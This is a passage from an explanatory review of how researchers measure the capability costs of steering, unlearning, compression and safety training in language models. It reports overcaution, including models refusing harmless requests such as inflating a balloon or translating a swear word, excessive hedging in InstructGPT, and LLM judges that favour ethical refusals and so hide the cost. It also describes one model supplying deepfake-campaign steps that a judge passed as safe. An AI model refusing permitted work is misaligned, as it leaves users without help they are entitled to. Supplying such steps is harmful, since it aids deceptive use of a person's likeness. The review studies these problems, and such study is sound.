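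Luo and colleagues therefore count an output as harmful only if it is also coherent. Even this wasn't enough for their smallest model, as they found when they added a second classifier, from a benchmark called HarmBench. These are the shares of all outputs that passed the coherence check and that each classifier labelled harmful:

| Model and intervention | Llama Guard | HarmBench | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
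| 9 billion parameters, sparse features | 14.7% | 13.8% | 0.65 |
| 2 billion parameters, ordinary steering | 42.3% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| 2 billion parameters, sparse features | 47.7% | 0.8% | 0.01 |

The classifiers mostly agree in the first two rows and almost completely disagree in the third. Llama Guard labels whether a response is unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier checks whether it does what the harmful request asked. Text that mentions dangerous things without providing real help can therefore trigger Llama Guard but not the HarmBench classifier. The outputs in the third row passed the coherence check, so they weren't simple loops, but the same intervention also removed much of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems.

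Dang and Ngo (2026) report an even starker case, in which two classifiers labelled the same collapsed outputs harmful 98.3% and 1.7% of the time. To see what this can do to a safety result, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of dangerous requests. An intervention makes 30% of its outputs collapse at random and changes nothing else. Harmful answers now make up 14% of the outputs. If both classifiers are correct about the coherent text, the first reports a harmful rate of

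$$0.14+0.30\times 0.983\approx 43\%,$$

and the second reports

$$0.14+0.30\times 0.017\approx 15\%.$$

The intervention seems to have made the model far more dangerous according to the first classifier and safer according to the second. The second result is closer to the truth about harm but more misleading for a developer. The rate fell only because the model often stopped writing usable text, so the developer would mistake a loss of capability for a gain in safety. Reporting the share of collapsed outputs separately, for both harmless and dangerous requests, avoids both mistakes.

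### Why multiple-choice scores barely move

Steering studies often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether steering damages a model's broader capabilities. Macocco and colleagues object that MMLU measures whether a model recognizes facts, while steering mostly changes how the model writes.

The scoring method adds to the problem. SteerScope, for example, takes the MMLU answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer. If steering lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.7 to 0.4 and the other three end up at 0.2 each, the score doesn't change.

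Damage can also build up over a long answer in a way that a one-token answer can't show. Suppose steering gives a model a 1% chance at each token of falling into a loop. A one-token answer is spoiled 1% of the time. For an answer of 200 tokens, the chance is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

As a control, Luo and colleagues switched off a large set of randomly chosen features in the 9-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell from 70.0% to 38.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.7% to 1.4%, so measuring them would not have revealed the problem either.

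MMLU is somewhat sensitive to damage. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 19 points lower on MMLU, and 44 to 50 points lower on GSM8K, with the sparse feature interventions than with ordinary steering that changed the activations by a similar amount. A large fall in MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a stable score is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Changed answers and worse answers

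Comparing a model's answers directly can reveal changes that multiple-choice tests miss. Dang and Ngo found that MMLU scores moved by at most 0.7 points while up to 88% of the answers to harmless requests changed, although most of the changed answers were not judged worse.

Neither the 88% nor the 0.7 measures capability cost. Counting changed answers treats every difference as damage, but a model can word a good answer in many ways. A slight change in its activations may alter one early word and, through it, everything that follows. If the model picks its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, two runs of the *unaltered* model will also give different answers to most requests.

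We want to know how many answers got worse, minus how many got better. Suppose that of 100 answers, 12 stay the same, 60 change without getting better or worse, 16 get worse and 12 get better. Then 88% of the answers changed, but the net loss is 4 answers. Even the 16 would be misleading by itself, because a noisy judge will label some answers as worse, and about as many as better, when there is no real difference. Having the judge compare two runs of the unaltered model shows how many such labels to expect from noise.

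The size of the losses also matters, but a count would be the same for sixteen slightly duller answers as for sixteen answers with a wrong medical dose. People would need to read the changed answers to tell these cases apart, but they could skip the unchanged ones, which can't contain a loss.

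## Machine unlearning and compression: what perplexity says about lost knowledge

Unlike activation steering, which mostly changes how a model writes, *unlearning* aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as a home address, the text of a copyrighted book or a step in making a pathogen. Retraining the model without that material is usually impractical, so developers train the finished model a little further to remove the knowledge. The capability cost is whatever else the model forgets. Perplexity is a convenient way to look for such losses because researchers can compute it on human-written text about any subject.

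### How gradient ascent spreads damage

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its loss *L*, the logarithm of its perplexity on the training text. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse on the text to be forgotten, *x*:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta).$$

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. If a model has learned that an author's father is a civil engineer, each step makes the words "civil engineer" less likely in its answer to a question about the father's job.

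This procedure changes weights that also help the model write about other engineers, other fathers and much else, so the damage isn't confined to one fact. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can keep rising for as long as training continues. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that ended up putting 93% of its probability on one token and writing "the the the".

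Newer methods are designed to limit the damage. Many combine unlearning on the *forget set* with ordinary training on a *retain set* of material the model should keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the original answers as rejected options in a comparison. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the forget set while keeping them stable on the retain set.

### Benchmarks and the knowledge around the target

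Three benchmarks are common in this research. TOFU has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget some authors and retain the others. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know the model learned about them from this training. MUSE uses real news articles and books, and tests for memorized passages, remembered facts, privacy leaks and whether the model is still useful. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, for instance in biology, and researchers usually pair it with general tests such as MMLU to see how much general ability remains.

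On TOFU, Cong and colleagues use ROUGE-L and a separate measure of retained facts to score the knowledge that remains after unlearning. General tests cover a much wider range of subjects, but they may include few questions close to the forgotten one, where damage is most likely.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage there. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions based on them, then removed any question answerable from the forget set. They also trained another model to search for valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows results for RMU and a version of gradient ascent that penalizes changes on the retain set, applied to two 7-billion-parameter models.

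| Test | RMU: before | RMU: after | Gradient ascent: before | Gradient ascent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.26 | 6.96 | 6.70 | 5.49 |
| Neighboring topics (1–10) | 7.85 | 4.50 | 7.26 | 2.26 |
| Questions found by searching (1–10) | 7.75 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.13 |

After RMU, the model's answers to 98.7% of the questions in the last row got the lowest possible score. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the search kept only questions that had produced very bad answers. The third row is more informative because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned models' answers. Scores still fell by 3 to 5 points, while MMLU fell by less than 2 percentage points. One question that the RMU model couldn't answer coherently was how virology relates to other sciences.

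These scores come from an LLM judge rather than human raters, but Ko and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring answers as typically incomplete or gibberish, which LLM judges are good at recognizing.

With another method based on gradient ascent, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even rose from 56.0% to 60.7%. But the model was trained on TruthfulQA questions, which made up the retain set. A score on retained material mainly shows that the protection worked for that material.

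### Perplexity at three distances

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately, using three methods and two models, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters. For every unlearned model, they divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it on three kinds of text: the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics.

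For every model and method, the average perplexity ratio was highest for the forgotten passages and lowest for passages on different topics. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, the three ratios were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42, so perplexity more than doubled even on text unrelated to the target. NPO and the third method, UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5 to 65%, but they may also have removed less knowledge.

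A higher perplexity doesn't prove that the model lost any facts, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the same passages and asked them without showing the passages. They did this for Llama with gradient ascent:

| Questions from | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
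| Different topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 |

Larger rises in perplexity came with larger drops in accuracy. This is useful evidence that the perplexity figures reflect lost knowledge, but it covers one model and one method, and Su and colleagues don't treat it as a general validation. With only three numbers to rank, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and the last two changes are close together.

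The changes in perplexity and accuracy match less well in size. Perplexity on the passages targeted for unlearning rose fivefold, yet the model still answered more than half the questions about them correctly. Gradient ascent directly raises perplexity, so it may make the original wording very unlikely while leaving the model able to pick the right answer from a list. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that would show in written answers, as they did for steered models. These results don't show how much of the mismatch comes from perplexity and how much from the test.

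The damage also depended on the forget set. With the same model, method and settings, the most damaging of the 100 sets did about twice as much damage as the least. Su and colleagues therefore trained a predictor that estimates the damage before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the forget set is to the text they want to protect. For gradient ascent, its predictions on topics left out of its training had a rank correlation of up to 0.93 with the measured damage. They were less accurate for NPO. The predictor could save a developer many trial runs, but it estimates changes in perplexity, so it is only as good a guide to lost knowledge as perplexity is.

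### Compression as a controlled comparison

Compression provides a larger body of evidence on that question. Its purpose is to make models smaller or cheaper to run, not safer, but researchers can control how much it damages a model and test abilities they know the original had. *Quantization* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so at four bits each number can take at most 16 values. *Pruning* sets many of the weights to zero.

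Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantized the activations of four models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also reduced accuracy more on questions that the model had to answer from memory.

Perplexity was much worse at showing the size of the loss. At the settings with the lowest perplexity, it rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on these questions fell by 10 to 23%. The lost facts were mostly rare ones. For most of the models, the best four-bit setting lost roughly half of the correct answers that none of the other three models had given, but only 6 to 9% of those that all three had given.

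Two kinds of damage can also produce nearly the same perplexity but have very different consequences. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the quantization error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall strength in each channel. Perplexity was 8.84 with the real error and 8.94 with the noise. Of the 777 questions that the original model had answered correctly, the model no longer answered 227 correctly with the real error and 506 with the noise.

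Perplexity also understated losses in retrieval, the ability to find information in the prompt. In a separate experiment, Sathyanarayanan and Xu altered the activations at a single point in the network. When this raised perplexity by 20 to 50%, models kept 96% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence, but only 55% at recalling which value the prompt had paired with a given key.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested rare words. They asked quantized models to define 429 words such as "pusillanimous", and scored the definitions against lists of accepted synonyms. These are two of the models at about 2.6 bits per weight, the strongest compression tested:

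| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise | Fall in correct definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.71 | 11.16 | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 11.80 | 17.42 | 47.6% | 43.6% |

A developer who saw only the rise in perplexity would have expected about the same damage in both models. Yet across nine such comparisons, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96, and perplexity ranks the two models in the table correctly. A metric can rank interventions almost perfectly and still be little help in judging whether a particular one is acceptable.

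The Granite model's losses were concentrated on rare words. Its correct definitions of 100 common words fell by only 12%, a drop that could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues cite contrary results from Wu and colleagues (2026), who found that compressed models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost proportionally more accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones.

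The ranking can fail when the task is further from ordinary text. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some tasks involved choosing a label, such as whether a sentence was positive, and others involved answering questions that mostly required finding and combining numbers. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.22.

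| Method | Perplexity | Points lost, labels | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gave the correct order for the labelling tasks. For numerical questions, it misplaced only GPTQ, which had lower perplexity than AWQ but lost three times as many points. The ranking still had 13 of the 15 pairs of methods in the right order, but the error matters in practice because a developer using perplexity to choose between these two mild methods would have picked the worse one.

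Perplexity also tracks accuracy better on some standard benchmarks than on others. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed models by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, and 0.20 for BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The difference isn't surprising, because picking a likely continuation is close to what perplexity measures.

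### How averaging hides rare losses

The arithmetic of perplexity explains much of this. Suppose a share *s* of a text's tokens falls in probability from *p* to *p*′ while the rest stay the same. Then

$$\frac{\text{perplexity after}}{\text{perplexity before}}=\left(\frac{p}{p'}\right)^{s}.$$

Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which 5 tokens state rare facts, such as a chemist's birthplace. The original model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, and after an intervention the probability is 0.01. The model would now probably get all five facts wrong if asked. But perplexity rises by a factor of only

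$$50^{0.005}\approx 1.02,$$

for example from 8 to 8.16.

If a different intervention makes every token in the text 10% less probable, perplexity rises by 11%, to about 8.9. The five facts still have a probability of 0.45 each, so the model would probably still answer correctly. The second intervention looks more than five times as harmful by perplexity, although only the first removed any knowledge. The first would raise perplexity by 11% only if the probability of each rare fact fell to about one in a billion. Averaging over all tokens can also hide a detoxified model's lost coverage of a dialect.

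Perplexity may rank compressed models so well because quantization disturbs the whole network. Damage to common words and rare facts therefore tends to grow together, and the first can be used to estimate the second. Unlearning methods target one subject and often train the model to preserve everything else, so the two kinds of damage may not grow together.

The RMU model's retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that researchers also commonly use to compute perplexity. Stable perplexity on WikiText would therefore show that the model had preserved its performance on the retain set, but would be little evidence that it could still explain what virologists do. Su and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring perplexity separately on nearby text. Even there, an average over whole passages can hide the loss of a few names and dates, so a developer also needs to ask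 the model questions about them.

### What n-gram entropy catches and misses

Some researchers check unlearned models for repetitive text with *n-gram entropy*, which is also a common fluency score in knowledge editing, where developers change single facts in a trained model. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) defines it from the frequencies of two-word and three-word sequences in the output. If *f*(*k*) is the share of all such sequences that are sequence *k*, the entropy is

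$$H=-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k).$$

The fluency score is a weighted average of the entropy for pairs and the entropy for triples. Higher values mean more varied text.

The score detects loops easily. "The the the" contains only one distinct word pair, so its entropy is 0 however long it continues. A long loop of three different words has three equally common pairs, which gives about 1.6 bits, while 100 words with no repeated pair give 6.6. Loops wrongly score well on perplexity because repetition is easy to predict.

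But the entropy depends only on how often sequences occur, so changing a date from 1912 to 1921 normally doesn't affect it. It also misses an error in Singh and colleagues' compressed Granite model, which had lost the meaning of "dirge" (a mournful song) and produced a sentence that began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". No pair of words repeats in the sentence, so it has the highest entropy possible for its length. Replacing "dirge" with "trip" would make the sentence sensible without changing its score.

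Short answers also score low on entropy. "I don't know" has two word pairs and one triple, so it scores at most 1 bit, less than the three-word loop. Some unlearning methods train models to give this kind of answer, so comparing their entropy with that of a model that gives longer answers could make a polite refusal look worse than broken text.

LLM judges can recognize loops and refusals, but they may also be instructed to overlook false content. *ReLearn* (2025) has GPT-4o rate relevance by whether an answer engages with the question's themes, even if it isn't completely accurate. That makes sense for facts the unlearned model was supposed to forget, but on questions about facts it was supposed to retain, a fluent answer with the wrong profession or birthplace could still get a high score.

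### Human ratings of unlearned models

Human ratings of unlearned models' writing seem to be rare. Cong and colleagues had three volunteers rate answers to 100 TOFU questions without knowing which model had written them. The table compares the volunteers' fluency ratings on retained questions with two automatic scores. D2F is Cong and colleagues' own method, and the DPO version trains the model to prefer safe replies such as "I don't know".

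| Model | Perplexity | LLM judge's fluency (1–5) | Human fluency (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.40 | 4.99 | not rated |
| Gradient ascent | 7.10 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| NPO | over 100 million | 3.80 | 1.38 |
| DPO | 7.18 | 3.87 | 2.55 |
| ReLearn | 21.43 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| D2F | 6.96 | 4.76 | 2.73 |

Gradient ascent and DPO had almost the same perplexity, but people found the DPO model's answers far more fluent. On the questions to be forgotten, gradient ascent lowered perplexity from 17.00 to 2.84, yet people rated its fluency at 1.06, barely above the minimum. Perplexity was presumably measured on the text the models wrote, since gradient ascent should make the correct answers less predictable.

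Perplexity did better on NPO, where it rose enormously and human ratings were low. The LLM judge gave NPO 3.80 out of 5, close to DPO's score, while people rated it slightly below gradient ascent. The judge scored a different and larger sample, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer who relied only on the judge would probably have underestimated the damage.

The volunteers did not rate the original model, so their scores compare unlearning methods but don't show how much any method reduced quality. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also used human annotators, on 50 answers in each of five languages, but mainly to check an automatic test of whether an answer matches the reference. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse to show whether an unlearned model still writes grammatical, coherent text, and uses an LLM judge to compare the outputs.

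At least one compression study has directly compared automatic and human estimates of the loss. Marchisio and colleagues (2024), cited by Singh and colleagues, studied quantized models in several languages. In Japanese, scores on automatic benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7%, while human ratings of answers to realistic prompts fell by 16.0%.

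## Safety training of chat models: refusals, benchmarks and LLM judges

In 2022, training a model on human preferences sharply lowered several of its benchmark scores, but people much preferred the new model. This is the reverse of what Marchisio and colleagues found for compression. Researchers call benchmark losses from such training an *alignment tax*, where alignment means getting a model to act as people intend.

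### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the outputs of several models. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

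The table shows scores for 175-billion-parameter models given a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests text continuation.

| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | With ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
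| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column is a remedy that Ouyang and colleagues tried. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on text of the kind GPT-3 had originally learned from. In simplified notation, the training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\pi(z)\right],$$

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and *z* is ordinary text. The β term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The γ term rewards low perplexity on ordinary text. In tests on a smaller model, a large enough γ restored the reading comprehension scores, while raising β to 100 times its usual value did not. The remedy worked less well without solved examples in the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter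 model's DROP score then fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in ordinary text brought it back only to 15.2.

Contractors preferred the answers of the model in the last column to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The model in the middle column had lost 18 points on SQuADv2, but they clearly preferred its answers to GPT-3's too. Mixing ordinary text into the training made little difference to their preferences.

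Preference training also made the model much better at following instructions, so the contractors could have preferred it to GPT-3 even if they had noticed a loss. The two trained models make a better comparison because both had learned to follow instructions, and people rated them about equally despite the 18-point gap.

One likely reason is that the contractors were rating different tasks. They judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of those requests asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% involved classification or question answering. A customer who needed facts extracted from documents might have noticed the loss.

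Part of the loss may also have come from the scoring. F1 here combines the share of the model's words that match the stored answer with the share of the stored answer that the model gave. In a DROP example, the stored answer is "25 to 44". If a model wrote "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", it would include all three words of the stored answer, but only three of its nine words would match, for an F1 of 0.5. The scores don't show how many of the lost points came from wrong answers and how many from correct but wordy ones.

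The contractors' preferences may even have created a capability cost by teaching InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, ratings by the same contractors would tend to understate this cost.

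InstructGPT was also not trained to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work, so their results don't show how refusal training affects capabilities.

### Safety training of reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which improves its results in subjects like mathematics. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding safety training to a model that already reasons this way. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In the DirectRefusal dataset, the chain of thought was always "I should not answer this question!" In the SafeChain dataset, it was long and specific to the question.

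| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

(AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. An automatic classifier counted the harmful answers.)

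DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. A drop that large is far too big to be due to chance. The evidence that SafeChain lowers accuracy is weaker, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the 10-point drop there amounts to three of them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning trade off against each other, but the results of training two other models on SafeChain data only partly fit this conclusion. The training lowered LIMO32B's GPQA accuracy by 8 points without making it safer (30.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 29.5% before). On a DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by only 1 point, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so its style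 was familiar. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy comes from training a model on unfamiliar text rather than from making it safer.

Other results are mixed. Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's developers found that it improved reasoning on some benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, DirectRefusal did the most damage to reasoning, although it has the shortest possible chain. The 2026 paper also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training.

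Researchers differ on whether a safety tax is unavoidable by definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training, so the tax is zero if performance does not fall. The second definition is more useful because it leaves the size of the tax to be measured. But it covers only reasoning, so a model could have no tax and still refuse many ordinary requests.

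Accuracy scores can also conflate impaired reasoning with refusal, because both count as wrong answers. A model that learned to generate the thought "I should not answer this question!" may get a mathematics problem wrong for either reason. The two problems call for different remedies, and counting refusals on the benchmarks would separate them.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Huang and colleagues give the example of a request for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f-word". The original reasoning model gave the right word, and the classifier labelled its answer as hate speech and offensive language. After training with SafeChain, the model wrongly replied that there was no equivalent beginning with *f*. After training with DirectRefusal, it refused, and the classifier labelled the refusal harmless. The refusal counts as a safety gain in the study, but a translator or a student of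 Spanish would probably see it as a loss.

Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. Perplexity and fluency classifiers can't detect it because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is grammatical and highly predictable. Suppose a model's answers have a perplexity of 8 and its refusals have a perplexity of 1.5. If the model starts refusing 10% of harmless requests, its average perplexity (averaging the logarithms over responses) falls to

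$$\exp(0.9\ln 8+0.1\ln 1.5)\approx 6.8,$$

which looks like an improvement. A multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the options doesn't give the model a chance to refuse.

*XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal directly, with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, one version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question "not meaningful" and didn't answer. Several leading models of the time refused many such requests, probably because they had become too sensitive to particular words, whatever the sentence meant. System prompts changed how often models refused, but not consistently enough to fix the problem.

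The basic score in an over-refusal test is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Researchers need to report it alongside the refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

The score also doesn't measure how often a model over-refuses in ordinary use. If a model refuses 20% of trick questions, such as those about balloons, but only 1% of real requests are of this type, these refusals affect 0.2% of all requests. The test is better suited to comparing a model before and after safety training, although developers who train on similar questions may improve the score without reducing over-refusal elsewhere.

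### How researchers detect refusals

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't help". This wrongly flags answers in which such a phrase is part of the requested text. For example, a good resignation letter may well contain "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". The search also misses refusals that are worded unexpectedly.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses keywords and an LLM judge to identify refusals. A very short response with a refusal phrase counts as a refusal, and a substantial response without one counts as an answer. The judge classifies longer responses that contain a refusal phrase. For example, it correctly labelled a response as a refusal when the model declined to write a tweet mocking people's appearance but offered to write a respectful one.

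This saves computation, but a long response that omits the requested details and contains no refusal phrase never reaches the judge. Yoon and colleagues found that such omissions are part of the capability cost of safety training, so a refusal count will understate that cost.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that an LLM judge detected refusals better than keywords did. To remove refusals from a set of edited texts, the researchers asked the judge about each text twice and removed the text if either answer was "yes". If the judge missed 10% of refusals, wrongly flagged 2% of real edits, and gave independent answers, asking twice would cut the misses to 1% but raise the false alarms to about 4%. That is sensible for cleaning data but not for measuring over-refusal, because if the true refusal rate were 1%, most of the flagged texts would be real edits.

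Whether a response counts as a refusal also depends on the benchmark's scoring rules. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), which tests voice assistants that can use external tools, counts an empty response as a refusal, but not a response that blames a technical problem. It counts help with a moral warning attached as help. These rules suit a test of whether an assistant carries out harmful instructions. They are less suited to measuring capability cost, because an empty response may be a malfunction rather than caution, and a false technical excuse is as unhelpful as any other refusal.

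A judge can also make the opposite mistake and accept a harmful response as safe. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for tactics to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person shown. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge found the response acceptable because of that section. Both models in the test refused the same request in English.

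LLM judges can classify refusals fairly well with detailed rules. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.5 a codebook and 25 worked examples, then compared its labels with human labels on 100 other responses. Agreement was moderate to high, and they went on to label 3,200 responses. But a judge that can identify refusals may still score them differently than users would.

### LLM judges and users on ethical refusals

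*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two unnamed models and pick the better response or declare a tie. The study used 49,938 comparisons in which the user sent only one message. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs of responses.

A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses sorted all the responses into five types and was right 88% of the time. An *ethical refusal* cites a concern such as harm or legality. A *technical refusal* cites a limitation, such as having no access to current news. Two other types cover responses that help but include an ethical or technical warning, and the fifth covers responses with neither a refusal nor a warning.

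Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. These figures exaggerate the gap between users and LLM judges because the LLMs declared far fewer ties, which raised the win rates for every type of response. The next table therefore leaves out ties and shows the percentage of the remaining comparisons that each type won, calculated from the published ratios of wins to losses.

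| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal or warning | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Both LLM judges rated ordinary responses and technical refusals about as users did, but they rated ethical refusals much more favorably than users did. Users liked ethical refusals least, while the judges rated them above technical refusals.

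When Pasch also adjusted for the length of a response, its similarity to the request and the features of the competing response, an ethical refusal raised the chance of losing by 27 percentage points when users judged, 16 when Llama did and 6 when GPT-4o did. Technical refusals raised it by 15, 25 and 18 points respectively, so the LLM judges were not generally lenient about refusals. Pasch suggests that safety training led them to favor ethical refusals, but the study can't establish the cause.

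Classifier errors probably don't explain the gap. Users and judges treated ordinary responses almost identically, so any ordinary responses mislabelled as ethical refusals would have narrowed the gap.

The more serious limitation is that Pasch didn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Someone who asks for help with a crime will probably dislike being refused, but a judge that favors the refusal may be right. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are correct. The study shows that users and judges rate ethical refusals differently, but not how much they differ on refusals of harmless requests. It also tested only two judges, both much weaker than today's best models.

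Judges can agree with people at a high rate overall and still have such a bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. Pasch took the judges' instructions from this paper. At most about 5% of the comparisons in Pasch's data included an ethical refusal, so a judge could disagree with users on all of those and still reach 80% agreement overall.

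Two other findings are compatible with Pasch's, though they may seem to conflict. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), user studies show that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare denials. Those studies compare refusals with one another, whereas users in Chatbot Arena could often choose a real answer instead. Yoon and colleagues' LLM judge detected a cost of safety training on harmless questions and mostly agreed with native speakers. A judge's bias toward refusals therefore doesn't always hide the cost, especially when much of it comes from incomplete answers.

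### How a judge that favors refusals hides a cost

Suppose safety training makes a model refuse 10% of harmless requests and leaves its other answers as good as before. Evaluators compare its responses with the original model's, without ties. On the 90% of requests that both models answer, each model wins half the time. On the rest, suppose the refusal wins 14% of the time with people and 38% with the judge, as in Pasch's data for users and GPT-4o. The safety-trained model's overall win rates are

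$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.14=46.4\%$$

with people and

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.38=48.8\%$$

with the judge. Compared with an even 50%, people see a loss of 3.6 points and the judge sees a loss of 1.2. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the human result would be statistically significant and the judge's would not. A developer who used the judge would probably report that safety training had no measurable cost.

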